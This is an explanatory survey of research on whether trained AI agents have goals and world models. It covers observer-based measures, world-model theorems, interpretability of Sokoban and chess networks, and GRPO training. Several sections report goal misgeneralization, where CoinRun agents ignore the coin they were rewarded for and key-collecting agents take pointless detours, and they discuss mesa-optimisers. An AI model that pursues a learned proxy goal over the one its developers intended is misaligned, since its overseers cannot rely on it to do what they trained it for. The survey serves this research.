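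| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The observer attributes the wall-following path to a device, although Shah thought an agent that follows walls out of a maze seemed somewhat goal-directed. But the observer considered only the four balloons as possible goals, not an exit.

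Another path shows how much the classification depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. If the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, the path scored 92.1 as an agent's and 64.5 as a device's, where a lower score means a better fit. If she allowed for occasional changes of goal, its score as an agent's path fell to 30.3. The same movements therefore went from almost certainly a device's to almost certainly an agent's.

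Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability. The result also depends on how much the observer can compute. With unlimited computing power, she could describe any agent as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length to its goal, so treating it as an agent would shorten her description by only a limited amount.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but measure how strongly a policy $\pi$ seems to pursue a particular utility function $U$. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

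$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$D$ stands for each decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ for what it can depend on, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of imaginary agents that pursue $U$ with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The formula finds the imaginary agent that best predicts the real agent's choices and measures how much better it does so than random guessing.

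A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is the maximum for a single choice between two options.

In the maze with four boxes, each trip has two such choices, so the highest score is 1.39. The imaginary agents take each route with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $\beta$ is 0 for a random agent, grows with competence, and is negative for agents that avoid what $U$ rewards. The planner and the Q-learner get the following scores, first before the cheese spoils and then on the trips afterwards when the Q-learner still goes to it.

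| Possible goal | Both agents, before | Planner, after | Q-learner, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food of the highest worth | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| The right-hand box at A | 1.39 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The planner scores 0.29 for the box at A because it consistently avoids that box, and the measure counts avoidance as well as pursuit. Goals that are easier to reach score lower. Before the cheese spoils, "either box at A" scores only 0.69 for both agents, because half of all routes reach one of those boxes, so reaching one is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where the best policy's score fell as they enlarged the target area.

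Shah's construction reappears if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score for some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the user choose variables that leave the actions out, such as which box the agent opens. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. But a user who leaves out the variable the system pursues may get a misleadingly low score, so the researchers treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness and accept that a low one doesn't prove its absence.

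*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that such models work badly when several agents respond to each other. If two mice are racing for one piece of cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

### Same record, different goals

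People who want to explain goals in terms of an agent's internals can point to the first column of scores in the maze example. Any measure based only on the agents' behavior before the cheese spoils must give both agents the same score for every possible goal. Yet someone who had looked inside them could have predicted that only the planner would change its route at once.

MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. Their measure applies to the circumstances in which the agent was observed, and a utility function may predict behaviour there only because it correlates with what the agent pursues. They suggest that interventions could help distinguish the two. Understanding a network's algorithm might do so more reliably, they say, but in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

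A defender of the observer's view can ask for more tests of behaviour. An experimenter who could rearrange the maze in every possible way and offer the agents gambles between boxes would soon tell them apart. But nobody can test a complicated system in every situation it might meet, and the situations that matter most may be too dangerous to try. Dennett's view also allows an observer to look inside an agent, and the observer has good reason to do so if knowing what the agent stores improves predictions of what it will do.

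*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that goals can also be hard to identify from a network's internals, because different networks may pursue the same goal by different internal means. Its researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals can't be found in networks, because sorting points into two classes is hardly a goal, and researchers usually study a network's activity while it works instead of its raw weights.

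The paper's other objection is harder to answer. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without a concept of cheese. Its internals would show that it is looking for yellow things, and only facts about its surroundings would explain why this amounts to looking for cheese. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track progress through a task. The paper interprets this to mean that a mouse can use its sense of progress to reach a goal that it never explicitly represents.

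## Do agents trained without a world model contain one?

If agents end up with a world model whether or not engineers give them one, the distinction between planners and model-free learners matters less than most of these views assume. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks, an observer can work out from its choices how the world responds to its actions. The proof holds for any architecture or training method. Its implications for goals depend on what it means for a policy to "contain" a model.

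### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The environment in the theorem is an MDP without a reward function. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

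A goal specifies a set of states, or of state-action pairs, and whether the agent must reach that set now, at the next step, or eventually. A task can combine several goals in sequence, and its depth $n$ is the number of goals in the sequence. A task can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must each have the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to compare its chances of completing the repair and of finding an engineer.

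The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means it receives the task as an input. Its failure rate $d$ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent. With $d = 0.1$, it must have at least 90% of the best possible chance of success at every task up to depth $n$. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time.

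The theorem says that the policy of such an agent fixes an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. Even a bad agent yields a good model if it can handle long enough tasks. With $d = 0.9$, the bound falls to 0.07 at a depth of about 900. But the model can be poor for rare events. If an event has probability 0.001, the bound at depth 100 and $d = 0.1$ is 0.005, five times that probability, so even a very capable agent's model may assign the event zero probability.

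The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the observer doesn't know this. The agent must first turn left or right, then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. The observer repeats the offer with different values of $k$ and watches only the first turn.

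| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 7$, which tells the observer that the door opens about seven times in ten. An agent with $d = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point, because on either side of it the worse bet has less than 90% of the better bet's chance. An agent with $d = 0.5$ could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer can get a closer estimate by asking for more pushes, which makes the task deeper. (Ten pushes give a depth of 21, since each push counts as two goals and the first turn as one.)

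These tasks are nearly questions about the probabilities, so it isn't very surprising that the answers reveal them. An agent could be excellent at reaching any place it is sent to but bad at betting on doors, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of such tasks, about $n$ for each transition, and they expect other sets of simple tasks to work too.

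Their second theorem shows that some range of this kind is necessary. It concerns agents that receive only goals for the next state. Such an agent needs to know that pushing opens the door more often than pulling, but not how often either works. Its choices are also compatible with a world where pushing and pulling work equally often, whether that is never, always or anything in between, so they put no limit on either probability. A short-sighted agent may still have a model, but its success isn't evidence that it does.

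Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. With 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.16 even for deep tasks. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.07 at depth 10 and 0.03 at depth 200. Every agent failed completely at some tasks, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked fairly well.

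However, these agents chose their actions by planning with a model they had learned from experience, and the procedure used only those actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the whole state, which is true of few real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some loss of accuracy.

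An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets has at least half the best possible chance of winning. It can therefore have a failure rate of 0.5 while revealing nothing, and Cifuentes has to assume that $d$ is below 0.5. The observer then looks at which first action is more probable. If the agent tries the transition $N$ times, which takes a depth of $2N+1$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-d)}{1-2d}$$

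For $P = 0.5$, $d = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, this comes to 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. As $d$ approaches 0.5, $L$ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

Cifuentes also found simpler bets for agents that don't randomise. The observer can let the agent bet on either one opening in one push or two failures in a row. If an ideal agent bets on the opening, then $P \ge (1-P)^2$, so $P$ is at least 0.38. With such bets, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than the original $1/\sqrt{n}$.

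The bound for randomising agents also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the tasks have no deadline, so after choosing its bet the agent can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough. It needs to know the odds, but it can win without ever learning where it is. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking a long time.

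The result also depends on the goals being about what happens in the world. If the goals concern only the agent's observations, and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. So an agent that is good at bringing about world states must know things that an agent aiming at its own observations can do without.

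### What one reward reveals

The observer supplies every goal in these theorems, so they don't show that an agent has goals of its own. A navigation app that finds the best route to any address contains a lot of information about roads, but that isn't evidence that it wants to go anywhere.

They also don't cover an agent trained on a single reward, like the rat in the maze. Suppose an observer knows that the four boxes are worth 0, 2, 3 and 4, but not which passage leads to which box. The policy "left, then right" is best in six of the 24 possible arrangements, those where the right-hand passage at A leads to the box worth 4. If the observer also learns that the agent would turn right at B, three arrangements remain. The left-hand passage at A leads to the empty box in one, the box worth 2 in another, and the box worth 3 in the third. The agent's policy is perfect in all three mazes, so the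 observer can't tell from it which one the agent is in.

Each of the agent's three choices halved the number of possible mazes, so the policy gave the observer three bits of information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, proved a general version. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities in a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and learns which policy is best for some known reward on states. If the reward isn't the same everywhere, the observer gains exactly

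$$n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

The main step is to relabel the actions, which turns any world in which one policy is best into an equally likely world in which another is best. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The best policy gives about 46 bits of information about all of them together, which is far too little to simulate the world.

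Stored values can reveal much more than a policy can. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learner in the maze stores 3.6 for turning left at the start and 2.7 for turning right. An observer who knows what each box is worth can use the stored values to work out where each turn leads. Junction A gives no reward and its best stored value is 4, so arriving there is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Arriving anywhere else is worth a different amount, so turning left must lead to A. The value of 4 for turning right at A matches only the cheese, and each of the other four entries also matches only one destination. The observer can therefore reconstruct the complete map from the Q-learner's table, even though no entry records where a turn leads.

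Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that this works for almost any reward function if the world is finite and nothing in it happens by chance. One exception is a maze with a reward only at the exit. Values there show how far each place is from the exit, so an observer can't tell apart two places at the same distance. The same problem arises if two boxes are worth the same. When actions have uncertain results, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. In some of these worlds, a single reward function isn't enough even if the observer knows the values of every policy at every discount factor.

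Letcher and colleagues also tested the idea on model-free agents. Their method, P-learning, reverses Q-learning. It keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until the two satisfy the Bellman equation. One agent had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its values were rough (normalised error 0.57), but the recovered model was very accurate (error 0.00012). Larger networks tended to perform better and contain better models.

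In another test, two agents learned to drive a car in a hilly valley, one with goals for the car's position and the other with goals for its speed. The world models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. Knowing an agent's world model may therefore reveal very little about what it was trained to do.

These results are better evidence that model-free training can produce a world model than the experiments by Richens and colleagues are. But these results come from small environments where the agent sees the whole state. The method also needs both the agent's values and its reward functions, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy.

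### A map that the agent doesn't use

An outside observer could combine the rows of the Q-learner's table to get a complete map of the maze, but the Q-learner never combines them. It goes back to the spoiled cheese without using a map, by looking up one row and comparing two numbers.

The goal-conditioned agent's 24 values also determine the map. But after someone swapped two passages and the agent relearned its values only at the junctions, its values at the start still reflected the old maze, so no single maze fitted all 24 values.

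The simulated arm shows the same gap in a trained network. After recovering the model, Letcher and colleagues used it to train new policies, which performed almost as well as possible at three tasks the agent had never practised. One was to reach a certain speed at each joint, though the agent's training had rewarded only positions. The original agent could not use what its values implied about speed. Letcher and colleagues call the ability to do these tasks hidden in the agent, but producing it required a second learning program and further training.

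Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but they say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An imaginary agent could meet all the theorem's conditions with an enormous table that lists the right action for every task and history. Like the table of tic-tac-toe moves that Shimi borrowed from Shah, it would play perfectly without looking ahead. An observer could recover the world's probabilities by querying the agent, even though it only looks up entries in the table.

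The conference poster for the work has a bolder title, *General agents need world models*, and concludes that there is no model-free path to human-level AI. This is right in the sense that nobody can train an agent to this standard without giving it enough information to simulate its world. But that doesn't mean the agent has to simulate anything. A real agent probably can't store an answer for every task, just as AlphaStar couldn't store one for every position, but the theorem doesn't show what the agent does instead.

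Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, argue for a similar reason that good performance doesn't show that a system has a world model. A program could predict the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They define a world model by the network's internal activity instead. A network contains a world model if some simple function turns this activity into a simplified description of the world, and it uses the model if that description also predicts some aspect of the network's output.

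A network could satisfy the first condition and fail the second. Suppose half of its internal activity encodes a map, but the layers that choose its output depend only on the other half. A researcher would find the map even though it had no effect on what the network did. Researchers usually rule this out by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to write Amazon reviews one character at a time. Researchers found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write positive text and fixing it at another made it write negative text, so the network was using the information.

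This distinction matters because a represented goal has to cause the agent's behaviour. A map that someone can deduce from a table of values doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a representation of cheese that the rest of the network never uses.

### Knowing the position and knowing the rules

Researchers also use "world model" to mean either a representation of how things are now, such as where the pieces stand on a board, or a model of how things would change after each possible action. A planner needs both. The theorems concern only the second, while much of the research on the insides of networks concerns the first.

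The best-known example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that they could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, although its input was just a list of moves. Working out the positions from that list requires taking account of which pieces each move flips, so the network must have learned something about the rules. But this shows only that it can keep track of a game as it is played, and a planner also has to work out what the board would look like after each move it is considering.

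According to Li and colleagues, later careful studies found that the Othello network represented the board but still relied on various brittle rules of thumb to make predictions. They suspect that many networks mix such rules with a world model. A world model that accounts for only part of a network's behaviour may stop helping in unfamiliar positions, where planning would be most useful.

Some of the representations found in a network may be patterns that were already in its input. For example, people tend to mention neighbouring places together, so statistics on which words appear near each other already contain a rough map of the world. The locations of cities found inside a language model may come from these statistics. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if a function as simple as the one that extracts it from the network can't also extract it directly from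 the input.

An agent's value estimates can depend on the right features of the present situation without the agent predicting what will happen next. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent trained to play the survival game Crafter with PPO, a model-free method. The researchers changed one thing in the game at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They concluded that its value function had formed an implicit world model. The test does show which features of a situation affect the estimate, but the Q-learner would respond in the same way, since moving the rat from junction B to junction A raises its best stored value from 3 to 4.

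Better evidence would be finding that a model-free network represents the results of moves it hasn't yet made, and that it chooses differently when someone edits those representations. Researchers have reported roughly this kind of plan in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. No theorem about the network's policy could have established that it contains such plans.

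## Do game-playing networks represent their targets?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network with no designed world model to play Sokoban, and found that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. A planner would improve with extra time, but so might a large collection of rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the inside of a network of the same type to find out whether it was planning or using such rules.

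### Reading a plan from a network's memory

Each puzzle has an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, in passes called ticks.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans in Sokoban would keep track of two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never). The researchers recorded 3,000 games and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict these answers from the network's memory. The probe gives each answer $k$ a score

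$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for one square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A probe this small, with 160 weights in total, can't do much planning of its own. It still predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes that received the board itself, even when those probes could also see the neighbouring squares.

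When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often for the whole puzzle and very early in the game. From tick to tick, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several grew at once. In one puzzle, the first route pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a route during the game, a new route formed around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network only sometimes used the shortcut. Arrows connected boxes to targets even in puzzles with the agent removed.

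These are selected examples, but two broader tests support them. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, the decoded plans became better at predicting its later actions. The other test used puzzles in which the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. An agent that builds its route backward from the far end would take longer to detect this problem in a longer corridor. To solve at least half of the puzzles, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two at 10 squares and three at 14. Stored responses to familiar positions wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

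### Writing a different route into the network

To test whether these plans affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues changed the memory of chosen squares by adding the weights that the probe uses to detect an answer:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. In each puzzle, they added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to one square to start the agent or box on the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes. The table gives the success rates.

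| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random probes varied a lot from probe to probe, so the advantage for box routes in the first layer is the least certain. The other advantages are large. The researchers also marked only the first step of the long route, and in the examples they decoded, the network's plan then included the rest.

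This is good evidence that a model-free agent can represent a plan and act on it. It is weaker evidence that the agent represents a goal, because the edits changed the route that the agent or a box took but not the boxes' destinations. The targets are also visible on the board at every step, so the network never has to choose a goal or remember one.

### A learned planner that doesn't count its steps

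Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network in more detail and found they could read its plans without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, the route channels, a high number at a square means the agent or a box will later move from there, usually in one particular direction. Another eight mainly mark the targets. When the researchers erased what the route channels had stored from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer puzzles. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

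Routes grow through the connections between channels. If a channel for pushing right is active at one square, it activates the same channel at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. The connections therefore encode where each push leads, which is part of a world model. Richens and colleagues' theorem shows only that an observer could deduce such a model from a capable agent's choices, whereas this network uses its model to build plans. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. Competing routes for a box suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic structure in four other networks from separate training runs.

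They suggest that the route channels also work somewhat like a value function, because they rate moves and the network picks the one with the higher rating. But these ratings don't match the reward. In training, the agent received 10 for solving a puzzle, 1 for putting a box on a target and −0.1 for every step, so it should prefer short routes. It usually takes them, but apparently only because routes grow gradually and a short one connects first.

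To check this, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to connect. The network chose the longer route, although the six extra pushes would reduce its reward by about 0.6. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

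An agent that aimed at reward, or at an accurate estimate of it, would have taken the short route both times. This supports Turner's claim that reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. The agent here is a planner, the kind for which his opponents thought the claim was least plausible. The network also has a separate critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues think probably counts the active squares in the route channels. The critic may therefore track the reward lost by taking a long route, even though that loss doesn't affect which route the network chooses.

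The researchers describe the network as the first clear example of an agentic "mesa-optimiser", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning. The description seems fair if getting boxes onto targets counts as the goal. But that goal is built into the connections that start routes at targets, and the researchers didn't find a separate part that someone could set to a different goal. They also can't explain everything the network does, such as when it switches from one box to another.

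### Chess moves that the network finds and doesn't play

Earlier evidence of this kind came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the program Leela Chess Zero, without the tree search that normally accompanies it. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly in a way that affected the best move. They then copied the network's activity on the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

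One important square was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Copying the activity there lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying activity at the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, or from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

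Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learned from the results of tree search. It may therefore have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner, whereas the Sokoban networks had no planner to imitate.

A network may find a good plan but not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have made if its computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some earlier layer but not in its final output. It still looked ahead successfully in these positions, since it represented the later moves and they affected the probability of the correct first move. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quieter move. When the researchers steered its activity away from a preference for safe positions, it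 found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. One part of the network therefore represented the winning line and another part assigned it a higher value, but the network played a different move. A researcher who had found only the plan or only the value would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the correct move.

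### Agents that ran past the coin

It can also be unclear which of several possible outcomes a trained agent is pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examined this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

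Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident as they run through a level, so how often they get it can be a misleading measure of whether they are pursuing it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any interest in coins.

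The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but every reward came with both getting a coin and reaching the end of the level, so reward couldn't determine which of the two the agent would pursue. Langosco and colleagues found that separating them by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later found coins anywhere in a level.

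"The end of the level" only loosely describes the original agent's goal. Its critic gave high values to images from the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The part that picked actions seemed to pursue moving right, while the critic valued being at the wall, and neither depended much on the coin. As with Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example, the goal one finds depends on which part of the agent one examines.

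Some learned goals started out as means to an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents used keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. After training in levels with twice as many chests as keys, they made detours to collect every key in levels where half the keys were useless. Training had done little to distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests.

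These experiments found behavioural goals and some of the critic's values. They didn't test for a plan, and the agents may not have had one, since an agent that always moves right doesn't need to represent where it is going.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top right-hand corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals of one of these networks. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent reached it in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes that made it choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would go to the cheese. The agent was more likely to do so if the cheese was close in a straight line, even when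 the researchers controlled for path length. Straight-line distance has no obvious relevance to a planner that compares routes, so something more like attraction to nearby cheese may explain the behaviour.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value also often drew the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze.

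This control was only partial, and it worked less well for places far from the usual path to the corner. On small mazes without cheese, the typical probability of a correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also help the agent find it.

This experiment is the closest of these to Wentworth's idea of retargeting a search, and it shows that a representation of the cheese's location guides the agent. But the edit may work by giving the agent a false belief instead of a new goal. Someone who wants cheese and is wrongly told that it is in the kitchen will go to the kitchen, but will still want cheese. Another edit, which subtracted the cheese's effect on the network's activity, often had the same result as hiding the cheese. The study found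 a representation of the target's location, but no plan for getting there and no separate representation that makes cheese the target.

### Replacing only the target

Some newer studies look for goals more directly. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network to predict recorded behaviour in a grid world. Unlike the targets in Sokoban, the subgoals behind this behaviour weren't marked in the input, so the network had to infer them. Probes could identify them from the network's later layers with about 50% accuracy, compared with 30% from earlier layers. But these were the subgoals of whatever agent had produced the recordings, and a network can represent another agent's goal to predict what it will do.

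*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that some agents head for places that resemble the goal in the critic's internal representation, even when a shorter path leads straight to the goal. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave every place in one room the opposite of the goal's representation to keep the agent away. Unlike moving the cheese, this changes how attractive a place is without changing where the goal is.

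In 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded a map from a language model agent. The map showed the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. If editing the map inside the model changed the agent's route, that would be stronger evidence that the agent uses the map to choose its moves.

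A more decisive test would be to change only the representation of the target and check whether the whole plan reorganises. In the Sokoban network, researchers could leave the board as it is and edit the channels that mark targets so that one target appears on a different square, without editing the channels for routes. If the target's representation controls the plan, the network should on its own grow a route backward from the new square, around any walls in the way and perhaps to a different box, and the agent should then push that box there. Edits of the same size to unrelated channels shouldn't have this effect.

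Bush and colleagues changed the network's route but kept its destination, while Mini and colleagues changed the destination in a network with no known plan. Changing the destination of a known plan may be difficult in Sokoban, because Taufeeque and colleagues found that some connections start routes directly from the image of a target. The edit might also have to change that signal at every step, since the network receives the board again each time. If nothing less worked, the network might not have a separate representation of its targets to replace.

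A successful edit might only give the network a false belief about where the target is. To show that the network has a selected goal, researchers would have to make it push boxes to a different kind of place, such as plain floor squares in the corners, without retraining it. No such edit in ordinary Sokoban could show whether the network aims at the state of the board or at its observation of the board, because its observation includes the whole board and the two never differ.

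## What language-model agents aim at

The most capable agents of 2026 are large language models trained to use tools such as code editors and web browsers. They fit neither of the two classic types of agent. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Much of that text describes the world and how people's actions change it, so the model learns a good deal about consequences. But it has no built-in planner that uses this knowledge, and it predicts text rather than states of the world.

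Companies then train the model further with reinforcement learning. They rarely publish all the details, but much of this training is model-free, and it often has no learned critic. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $n$ answers to the same problem, and a grader, often a program that runs tests, gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The answer's advantage is a measure of how much better it did than the group:

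$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes four programs, and the one that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the std is 0.43, so the passing program has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four pass, the model learns nothing from the problem, because no answer did better than the rest.

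This update is essentially REINFORCE with the advantage in place of the return. Many older methods use a critic to estimate how well the agent should have done, but this one uses the group's average instead. The trained agent therefore has no value network like AlphaZero's to score its plans.

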